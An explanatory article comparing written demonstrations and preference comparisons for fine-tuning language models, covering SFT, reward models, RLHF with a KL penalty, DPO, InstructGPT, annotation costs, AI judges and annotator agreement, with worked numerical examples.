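# Written demonstrations and preference comparisons as ways to correct language models

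## How do demonstrations and comparisons each change a model?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, that could come next. Running it repeatedly produces an answer one token at a time. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of raw text, mostly from the web. They then train the resulting base model further, on much less data, so that it behaves as an assistant. At that stage, developers have corrected bad behaviour mainly with two kinds of data. A demonstration is a prompt together with a written answer for the model to reproduce. A comparison is a judgement that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. People called annotators write the demonstrations and make the comparisons, though developers often use a second model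 instead.

A base model needs correcting because it continues text, and the continuation may not answer the user's question. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with the capitals of Germany and Italy. A base model has also learned the errors in its training text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should know about a misconception held by half of all people, but that nobody wants the model to assert it half the time.

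A single prompt, such as "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?", can be used for both kinds of correction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that when GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, was given this prompt, its output included the line "When you eat socks, you are tasting the essence of enlightenment."

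To correct this, an annotator can write a demonstration, which is the answer the model should have given, perhaps beginning "There is no benefit in eating socks". The annotator can instead make a comparison by reading two answers the model generated, the one about enlightenment and a vaguer one saying that opinions differ, and marking the vaguer one as better. Unlike a demonstration, which contains the full text of a good answer, a comparison contains only one bit of information, and both answers may be bad.

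### Supervised fine-tuning

Training on demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Roboticists call the same procedure behaviour cloning. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y^* = (y^*_1, \dots, y^*_T)$ for the annotator's answer, which is $T$ tokens long. Let $p_t$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $t$ of this answer, when it has the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens to go on. The probability of the whole answer is the product

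$$\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T.$$

The loss, which is the quantity that training makes smaller, is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the demonstrations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\big(\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \cdots + \log p_T\big).$$

Lowering the loss makes the expert's answer a more likely completion of the prompt, "token by token", as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) puts it. A token that the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while a token at 0.02 adds 3.9. Pretraining uses the same loss, but Lambert notes that when developers train on demonstrations, they leave out the prompt's tokens, so that the model learns to write answers and not users' questions, and they usually take steps ten to a hundred times smaller than in pretraining.

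A language model computes a raw score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the gradient of the loss with respect to those scores as the model's probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the demonstrated token and 0 everywhere else. Training moves against the gradient, so each step pushes the demonstrated token's score up and every other token's score down, with the largest decreases for the most likely of the others. Suppose a demonstration continues "There is" with "no", and the model gives "a" a probability of 0.6, "little" 0.2, "no" 0.1 and all other tokens 0.1 between them. The step pushes the score of "no" up in proportion to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, the score of "a" down in proportion to 0.6, and the score of "little" down in proportion to 0.2.

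SFT lowers the probability of "little" even though the word could have led to a good sentence, such as "There is little point in eating socks". *ProFit* (2026) attributes what it calls "surface-form overfitting", where the model learns the annotator's wording along with the content, to this indiscriminate suppression of alternatives, including valid paraphrases. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) rewrites SFT as a kind of reinforcement learning in which each demonstrated token earns a constant credit of 1, so the word "no", on which the truth of the sentence depends, counts as much as "in". SFT also trains the model to predict each next token only after the annotator's words, never after its own.

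The false answer is not in the loss, so it becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, as *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) notes about SFT in general. A demonstration therefore contains no information about which of the model's current answers are bad.

### Reward models

A comparison does contain such information, though only in relative form: the winner may still be a poor answer. To get a training signal out of it, developers need an assumption about where the judgement came from. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, its reward, and that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

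$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. The answer with the higher reward wins three times in four if the gap is ln 3 (about 1.10), and nine times in ten if it is ln 9 (about 2.20).

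Suppose the sock question has only three possible answers: the false one about enlightenment, the vague one, and a correct one that rejects the premise. Suppose also that judges prefer the vague answer to the false one 75% of the time, and the correct answer to the vague one 75% of the time. Rewards of 0, ln 3 and ln 9, respectively, fit those figures. They also predict that the correct answer would beat the false one 90% of the time, although nobody has compared those two.

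Rewards are hidden, so developers estimate them with a reward model. This is usually a language model whose last layer they replace with one that outputs a single number. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}} \big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of comparisons, $y_w$ for the winning answer, $y_l$ for the losing one, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the set. A pair with equal scores costs 0.69. If the winner's score is higher by ln 9 the cost drops to 0.11, and if it is lower by ln 9 the cost is 2.30.

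### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

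Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of prompts, and $y \sim \pi_\theta$ means that the answers come from the model being trained, which makes them on-policy data. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's own answers. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model shifts towards answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

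According to Rafailov and colleagues, this KL penalty keeps the language model's answers close to those the reward model learned from, where its scores are accurate. The penalty also keeps the language model from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer. Lambert writes that RLHF works at the level of responses while SFT works at the level of tokens, since RLHF scores each answer as a whole and doesn't use any annotator's wording.

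The best possible solution has an exact form. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising the average of $\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}} - r/\beta$. The last two terms together are minus the logarithm of $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, which becomes a proper probability distribution after division by its own sum, $Z(x)$. The quantity to minimise is then a KL divergence from that distribution, less the constant $\log Z(x)$. A KL divergence is smallest when its two arguments coincide, and so the optimum is

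$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the reference model gives the false answer a probability of 0.6, the vague one 0.3 and the correct one 0.1. At $\beta = 1$ the factors are 1, 3 and 9, and multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, which add up to 2.4. At $\beta = 0.5$ the factors are squared, giving 1, 9 and 81, and the products add up to 11.4.

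| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 2 | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.6 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Vague | 0.3 | ln 3 | 0.37 | 0.375 | 0.24 |
| Correct | 0.1 | ln 9 | 0.21 | 0.375 | 0.71 |

At $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives the correct answer no more often than the vague one. Annotators prefer the correct answer three times in four, but it started with a third of the vague answer's probability. The model still gives the false answer a quarter of the time, and more training would not change that, because the mixture in the table is already the optimum. A model that always gave the correct answer would get a reward of 2.20 and a penalty of ln 10, or 2.30, so it would score −0.11. The untouched model scores 0.55, and the mixture scores 0.88. A lower $\beta$ makes the correct answer more likely, but it also makes the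 result depend more on the reward model, which is only an estimate. This is one of the limits on what comparisons can achieve.

### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF is cumbersome, since it needs a separate reward model and a supply of fresh answers throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round both. They solved the formula for the optimum for the reward instead of for the probabilities. Let $\rho^*(y) = \pi^*(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the factor by which the optimum multiplies the old probability of an answer. Then

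$$r(x, y) = \beta \big(\log \rho^*(y) + \log Z(x)\big).$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that applies directly to the language model. With $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ as the same factor for the model in training, and the other symbols as before, it is

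$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\big].$$

This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Each term of the form $\beta \log \rho_\theta$ acts as a reward and measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability. In the three-answer example, with $\beta = 1$, the correct answer's probability rose from 0.1 to 0.375, a factor of 3.75, and the false one's fell from 0.6 to 0.25, a factor of 0.417. The ratio of the two factors is 9, and its logarithm matches the reward gap of ln 9.

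One step of DPO raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is weighted by $\sigma$ of the rejected response's implicit reward minus the preferred response's, so it is larger when the model is more wrong about the pair. The weight starts at 0.5, when the model and the reference are identical, and falls to 0.1 once the preferred response's implicit reward is higher by ln 9. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

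DPO can directly push down the probability of a particular bad answer, which SFT cannot do. The drawback is that its loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser, not on where the rest of the probability goes. Suppose a single comparison ranks the correct answer above a vague one, with $\beta = 1$. Training raises the probability of a false answer from 0.6 to 0.90, while lowering the vague answer from 0.3 to 0.02 and the correct one from 0.1 to 0.08. The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.08 because the vague answer has fallen fifteenfold and the correct one only slightly, yet the model is now more likely to give the false answer.

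That case is contrived, and a second comparison involving the false answer would rule it out, but milder versions do occur. Lambert describes DPO lowering the probability of both answers, the rejected one more than the chosen one. The lost probability tends to move to whichever output was most probable before the update, a pattern that *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* discusses as the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) compared DPO and SFT at the same learning rate and found that the model's confidence in most responses decayed much faster under DPO.

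### Answers the model almost never gives

Under the KL-penalised objective, the best model's probability for an answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward, so a probability of zero stays zero. If the reference model never produced the correct answer about socks, the best model would never produce it either, however high its reward.

Real networks do not assign a probability of exactly zero, but a very small one has nearly the same effect. If the reference model gives the false answer a probability of 0.6, the vague one 0.4, and the correct one about one in a million, the optimum at $\beta = 1$ raises the correct answer to about five in a million, and at $\beta = 0.5$ to about nineteen in a million. Raising it to one half would take a $\beta$ of roughly 0.085. In practice the correct answer is even harder to reach, because RLHF learns from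 answers that the model generates, and the correct one would come up for scoring only about once in a million attempts. Annotators who compare the model's own answers would not see it either.

Training on a demonstration raises the probability of each demonstrated token. The upward push is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so it is strongest where the model is least likely to produce the token unaided. As *Distill Where You Fail* notes, SFT minimises the forward KL divergence. This divergence averages over the demonstrators' answers and becomes very large wherever they write something to which the model assigns a very low probability. The penalty in RLHF uses the reverse divergence, which averages over the model's answers and becomes very large wherever the model produces something to which the reference model assigns a very low probability. SFT therefore pulls the model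 towards the demonstrators' text, while the RLHF penalty keeps it near its starting point.

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, encountered this with school mathematics. Their base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, often answered problems with a bare word or phrase, even when told to work step by step. DPO on the base model with 10,000 comparisons produced some multi-step working, but the model did not learn the required format and its scores hardly improved. When they first used a tenth of the same data for demonstrations, which changed the reference model itself, the model learned the format and its accuracy rose substantially. Lowering $\beta$ without any demonstrations helped only slightly, as expected from the formula, because step-by-step answers were rare in the unchanged reference model and a weaker penalty let DPO move only a little further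 towards them.

### InstructGPT

The classic example of using both kinds of data is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 (Ouyang et al., 2022). ChatGPT followed the same method later that year. Contractors first wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had made up themselves, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them to produce the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, mostly from customers, which gave between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt. These comparisons overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model they trained on it overfitted after a single pass. They therefore kept all the comparisons from a prompt together as one training item. The last stage used about 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels. The SFT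 model generated answers, the reward model scored them, and the researchers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train the model towards higher scores, with a KL penalty for diverging from the original SFT model. For the main variant, they also mixed in ordinary pretraining text to stop the model from getting worse at standard language tasks.

Annotators then judged the outputs on prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. From worst to best, they ranked plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a carefully chosen set of examples in its prompt, the SFT model, and InstructGPT, which had additional training on comparisons. At 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of cases, to the prompted version in 71%, and to the SFT model in about 73%. They even preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. These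 results show the effect of adding comparisons to demonstrations, but not of using comparisons instead, because InstructGPT had been through both stages and had seen far more prompts.

Combining the two methods did not fix the sock question either. InstructGPT no longer mentioned enlightenment, but it replied that there was no clear answer and then went through several theories about why a meditator might need to eat a sock. In the terms of the example, probability had moved from the false answer to the vague one. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training set had too few prompts with false premises. They also thought that their instructions had led annotators to reward hedging, and that the reward model had learned this preference. Under the stricter guidelines for the final evaluation, an answer should refute a false premise instead of claiming uncertainty.

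Developers have since rearranged and enlarged the recipe, as Lambert recounts. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million demonstrations, most of them written by other models, and about a million comparisons. It then added a short stage of reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so no reward model is needed. DeepSeek trained R1, a reasoning model from 2025, mostly this way and used preference reward models only near the end, for general requests. In several recipes from 2026, developers start with general SFT and train a set of specialist models from the result, each with more SFT and a lot of reinforcement learning. They then combine the specialists' skills in one final model by training it on the specialists' corrections to its own answers.

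## What does one example of each kind cost?

Developers of leading models seldom disclose what they pay annotators, as Raghavendra and colleagues note, so public prices come mostly from a few research papers. Lambert puts the price of a human comparison in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a comparison by an AI judge costs less than a cent. The published prices for demonstrations are older, and the figure Raghavendra and colleagues cite for human work is the price of a different job.

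### Published prices

Raghavendra and colleagues priced both kinds of data for school mathematics, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the annotator. At February 2025 rates, a demonstration cost 0.23 cents and a comparison 0.11 cents. GPT-4o had more to do for a demonstration because it wrote a full step-by-step solution. The researchers kept only solutions with the right final answer. For the comparisons, GPT-4o only scored answers from 1 to 5. A small Llama model that the researchers had already trained on 1,000 demonstrations wrote those answers, and the comparison price excludes the cost of generating them. Neither price includes the prompts, which came from existing datasets.

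The cited costs for human work are 50 cents to a dollar per demonstration and 67 cents per comparison. The first figure comes from *Dynabench* (2021), a proposal for tests that people keep updating with examples that fool current models. The figure is for natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. An annotator writes one short sentence, and others check the label. Each checked example cost about 50 cents in one dataset, 64 cents in another, and about a dollar in a third, where the sentence also had to fool a model. None of these examples is an answer to a user's prompt, and such an answer may run to several hundred words.

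The 67 cents comes from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a study of AI judges. Raghavendra and colleagues describe it as the amount paid for each comparison in that study, but the study's appendix calculates it from a price list. Google Cloud charged about 11 cents per 50 words for classification work, and a Reddit post with two candidate summaries averaged 304 words, which gives 304 × 11 / 50 = 67 cents.

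Raghavendra and colleagues conclude from these figures that a human demonstration costs one to two times as much as a comparison, but dividing the numbers gives 0.75 to 1.5 times. Both ranges compare writing one sentence with reading 304 words, so they are weak evidence about the cost of writing a chatbot's answers.

Annotators' time is a better guide to cost. For inference examples, *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) gives minimum times of 45 seconds to label an existing example and one minute to write a new one. At the paper's assumed wage of 15 dollars an hour, labeling costs about 19 cents and writing costs 25. The gap should widen with longer answers. If an annotator reads 200 words a minute and composes 20, reading two 200-word answers takes two minutes and writing one takes ten. Both tasks also include fixed work, such as reading the prompt,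 which keeps the gap small when the text is a single sentence.

Longer answers also make comparisons more expensive. At Google's 2023 rate, a pair of 1,000-word answers would have cost 4.40 dollars to judge, without counting the prompt. The price also depends on wages and on how many people label each example. *Distill or Annotate?* (2023) calculates the price of labelling the stance of a tweet from a wage of 15 dollars an hour, a speed of 82 tweets an hour and two annotators per tweet, which comes to about 37 cents. If a specialist charged 100 dollars an hour, and needed 90 minutes to write a solution and 20 minutes to compare two, the demonstration would cost 150 dollars and the comparison about 33.

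### What a price per label leaves out

Buying labels involves a lot of work besides the labelling itself. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts, and released about 65,000 comparisons. Collecting the training data took thousands of annotator hours. The researchers first judged many summaries themselves and wrote instructions. They hired annotators through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, paid them to train on a shared set of examples, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. They also built their own labelling website, held office hours and answered questions in a chat room.

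Not all of the paid labelling time went into new comparisons. Each annotator got 10 to 20% of their questions from a shared pool, so that the researchers could check how well people agreed. Before comparing two summaries, annotators also had to write down, without seeing the original post, what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities. Because the researchers paid by the hour, both practices raised the cost of a comparison.

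Fixed costs such as training add more to the cost of each example in small projects. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, gave an hour of training to 33 annotators, each of whom then judged 40 pairs of answers and rated 80 answers individually. At 15 dollars an hour, the training would add 12.5 cents to each of those 120 judgements. If each annotator made 4,000 judgements, it would add less than half a cent to each.

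Buyers also discard some of the data they pay for. According to Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data*, a smaller contract for human comparisons costs about 500,000 dollars. The vendor typically delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches because of poor quality. If a team discards a quarter of the labels it buys, each one it uses costs a third more than the contract price per label.

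Comparisons also lose value as the model changes, because they work best when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative. A batch may be out of date by the time a team is ready to use it. Demonstrations mostly avoid this problem because they do not depend on the model's own answers, and Lambert describes buying them as less of a rush. A developer can reuse demonstrations on the next base model but may have to buy new comparisons.

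Stiennon and colleagues did not collect an equally large set of demonstrations to compare with their method, because it was "prohibitively expensive". They had in mind a similar amount of annotator time, which would have roughly doubled an already large labelling bill, so their remark does not mean that a demonstration cost far more than a comparison.

The remaining cost is computing. Reinforcement learning for the summarisation model with 6.7 billion parameters took about 320 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). In 2025, Raghavendra and colleagues could rent a GPU for 1.75 dollars an hour. At that price, the training would cost 13,440 dollars, or about 21 cents for each of the 65,000 comparisons. This is a rough conversion because the hardware differs.

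Small fine-tuning runs are much cheaper. Raghavendra and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, using a method that updates only a small set of added weights. The cost works out to 0.0175 cents per example, although their paper gives 0.001. This is negligible next to the cost of human labour, and about a thirteenth of the price of one of their synthetic demonstrations.

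Large models take much more computing to train. For Olmo 3, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, the developers tried four learning rates for SFT, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, a total of 1,536 GPU-days. They later extended its reinforcement learning, which used automatically checkable answers instead of comparisons, for 21 days on 224 GPUs, or 4,704 GPU-days. Lambert, who reports these figures, adds that working out a training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computing of the last few runs.

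### How much information a label contains

A price per comparison can also be misleading because comparisons from the same ranking overlap. A ranking of $k$ answers contains $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, but there are only $k!$ possible orders, so the ranking contains at most $\log_2(k!)$ bits of information.

| Answers ranked | Pairs | Most information (bits) | Bits per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
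| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 0.51 |

If an annotator ranks three answers about socks, with the correct one first, the vague one second and the false one last, the ranking yields three pairs. The preference for the correct answer over the false one follows from the other two, so counting it as a separate purchase makes the data look cheaper than it is.

In *HRLAIF* (2024), human annotation cost 6.3 yuan for a single pair, with three annotators on each, and about 150 yuan for a prompt with nine answers, which form 36 pairs. The larger set cost about 4.2 yuan per pair, a third less. But ordering nine answers gives at most 18.5 bits of information, so each bit cost at least 8.1 yuan, compared with at least 6.3 yuan for a separate pair, which gives at most one bit. The overlapping judgements still have some use because they help to expose mistakes.

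Mistakes reduce the information further. Suppose that both answers are equally likely to be better and an annotator picks the right one with probability $p$. The label then contains

$$I(p) = 1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. On a subset of the summarisation data with enough repeated labels, Stiennon and colleagues found that a single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and a majority vote of three agreed 77% of the time. Taking the researchers' choice as right, the single label contains 0.14 bits and the vote 0.22. Three single labels on three different pairs would contain 0.43 bits for the same money. This supports the project's usual practice of buying one label per comparison, although the researchers themselves agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

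A demonstration contains far more text than a preference label, but the model could already have predicted much of it. The information new to the model is the sum of $-\log_2 p_t$ over the answer's tokens, which is the SFT loss in different units. If the model gives 180 tokens of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.9 each and the other 20 a probability of 0.02 each, the 180 predictable tokens contribute about 27 bits and the 20 surprising ones about 113, for a total of about 140.

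Even if this demonstration cost ten times as much as a comparison, it would provide at least 14 times as many bits per dollar. But many of its 140 bits describe only the annotator's wording, so the price per bit doesn't show which purchase improves a model more. In experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues, the better purchase depended on the size of the budget.

### AI judges and targeted human labels

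In 2023, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated that an AI comparison cost 6 cents, less than a tenth of its estimate for a human one. It assumed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would read a prompt of 830 tokens and write 61 tokens of reasoning, and would do so twice with the answers in opposite orders, because judges tend to favour an answer based on its position. By early 2025, Raghavendra and colleagues were paying 0.11 cents per judgement from GPT-4o on a different task. Lambert points out that the cost of human labour has meanwhile stayed roughly constant.

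Cheap AI labels could train a model about as well as human labels, at least on easy material. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which used Google's PaLM 2 models, people preferred summaries from the model trained on AI comparisons to those from the SFT model 71% of the time, versus 73% for the model trained on human comparisons. When people compared the AI-trained and human-trained models directly, they split evenly.

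Harder judgements needed more careful labelling. In *HRLAIF*, GPT-3.5 labelled nine answers to a prompt for 0.32 yuan, hundreds of times less than human labellers charged, but its labels on mathematics problems were only 56% accurate. A multi-stage procedure raised the accuracy to 80% and the average price per prompt to only 0.35 yuan. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

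Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons have high noise and low bias, while AI comparisons have the reverse. This matters for the price because buying more comparisons averages out random errors but not systematic ones, such as a judge's preference for long answers.

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) try to use human effort only where the AI judge is likely to be wrong. A general-purpose model such as GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They then sort the pairs by the gap between the reward model's scores for the AI's chosen answer and the rejected one. A large positive gap means the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data, and such labels are usually right. A small or negative gap means the label conflicts with that pattern, or the reward model found nothing in the pair to distinguish the answers.

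The researchers reverse the labels at the very bottom of the list and have people label the pairs just above. They then give each human label extra weight, leave out the doubtful AI labels, train a new reward model and repeat the process.

The researchers tested RLTHF on 161,000 comparisons of helpful and harmless answers published by Anthropic. Human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 74.7%, which GPT-4o achieved alone, to 89.6%. On the Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. They then used DPO to train models on Anthropic's data. The model trained with RLTHF's labels beat the SFT model in 58.1% of cases, compared with 55.7% for the model trained only on human labels and 49.2% for the one trained only on GPT-4o's labels.

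Xu and colleagues give no price. If a human label costs a dollar and an AI label costs a cent, labelling 6% of the pairs by hand and the rest with AI lowers the average cost per pair from a dollar to about seven cents. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the pairs left for people are the difficult ones, which take longer to judge, and the annotators must be available for several rounds.

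The experiment also took its "human" labels from the existing datasets instead of new annotators. The researchers first reversed the 20 to 25% of labels that a reward model disagreed with. This made the labels more consistent than real annotators' would be, and easier for another reward model to learn.

People still buy human comparisons. Lambert writes that AI companies see them as a major technical advantage, and that Nvidia has combined human comparisons from the labelling company Scale AI with AI feedback. He recommends that newcomers try AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human data later. Human data may give finer control over a product's behaviour, but he says nobody has studied this.

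According to Lambert, most human data work other than comparisons now goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do. Buyers have to book mathematics and coding annotators weeks ahead. In 2021, *Dynabench* predicted that human examples of this sort would get more expensive, because annotators fool better models less often and buyers pay for the failed attempts too.

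## What skill does it take to write a good answer, and to judge one?

A common argument for comparisons is that people can recognise a good answer that they could not have written. Many people who can't write a joke can tell which of two is funnier, and checking a finished sudoku takes less skill than solving one. Researchers call this difference in difficulty the generation-verification gap. If the gap is wide, a developer has many more people to choose from when recruiting judges than when recruiting writers, and those judges can correct a model that writes better than they do.

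*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of human feedback to the observation that for many tasks nobody can write a formula for what makes an output good, but people often know a good output when they see it. This makes judging an output easier than writing a formula, but it doesn't show that judging is easier than writing an answer.

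Judging an answer can be harder than writing one. An annotator who writes about socks and meditation can keep to what they know, but a judge has to assess whatever the model wrote. If an answer cites a study of blood flow in the feet, the judge has to find out whether the study exists.

### How OpenAI chose its annotators

In the InstructGPT project, the same contractors wrote demonstrations and judged answers, so the results can't separate the two skills. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 people through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, using a test that shows what OpenAI looked for. Candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as violent or political material, and ranked several answers from a model by quality. The researchers measured how often both sets of judgements matched their own. Candidates also wrote answers to a few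 sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers scored these from 1 to 7. The test also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

The rough pass marks were 75% agreement for the flagging and ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the writing. Researchers in OpenAI's earlier summarisation project agreed with one another about 75% of the time, so the first mark is less lenient than it may look. None of the tests required specialist knowledge, and most of the demonstrations the contractors went on to write were short. They averaged 38 tokens for prompts the contractors had made up themselves, with half at 18 tokens or fewer, and 88 tokens for customers' prompts.

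The summarisation project emphasised training more. During the paid training, annotators were shown immediately, for some pairs, which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Stiennon and colleagues later showed annotators where they had disagreed on the shared calibration questions, discussed some cases in video calls, and dismissed the weakest annotators as the project went on. Of the 21 annotators who answered a survey, 18 had a university degree and one had a doctorate.

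The researchers also tried leaving out the labels of the remaining annotators who agreed with them less often, but this did not improve the reward model's accuracy. Labels that annotators were unsure about were less useful than confident ones, but including them still improved the reward model. Labels from mediocre judges can therefore still be useful, at least after the worst judges have been removed.

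### How often annotators agree

InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time when judging answers. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them. This group produced no training data and agreed 77.3% of the time. The two groups may have judged answers of different difficulty, and the first was screened mainly for sensitivity to harmful content, but annotators clearly didn't need screening to agree this often.

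The researchers also split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of annotators in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. Most of what the models learned was therefore not specific to particular annotators.

In the summarisation project, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% (±2) of the time on pairs of summaries from one small SFT model, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% (±4) of the time. These figures provide no evidence that the researchers were better judges than the annotators they had trained.

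Agreement depended heavily on how hard the pair was to judge. Researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same RLHF model, and about 80% on the easiest, where one came from an SFT model and the other from a person. After discussing the pairs with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time.

Agreement rates also give a rough idea of how often each annotator is right. Suppose that every pair has a better answer, and that two annotators each pick it with probability $p$, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so an agreement rate of 72%, the rate between annotators in the summarisation project's training data, means

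$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.72, \qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2 \times 0.72 - 1}}{2} \approx 0.83.$$

Each annotator is right about 83% of the time. A majority of three is right when all three are, or when exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.92.$$

A third party who is also right 83% of the time should then agree with the majority in 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 of cases, or about 78%. This is close to the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues observed, up from 72%.

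The match is informative because a different explanation of the 72% agreement would lead to a different result. Suppose that everyone agrees on 44% of the pairs and chooses at random on the other 56%, which are pure matters of taste. Two annotators would still agree 72% of the time, but a majority of three would agree with someone else no more often than a single annotator does. The observed rise suggests that much of the disagreement was individual error, which voting can cancel, though with margins of error of a few points the data can't rule out a mixture of error and taste.

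Dsouza and Kovatchev had student annotators both compare and score the same 720 pairs of answers, and found that comparing was hardly more consistent than scoring. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.40 for the direct comparisons and 0.38 for preferences worked out from the two separate scores. An annotator's own scores implied the same choice as their direct comparison only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a choice. People often assume that comparing two answers is easier than scoring each one, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, chose comparisons partly because people had struggled to give consistent scores in early experiments.

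### Mistakes that annotators share

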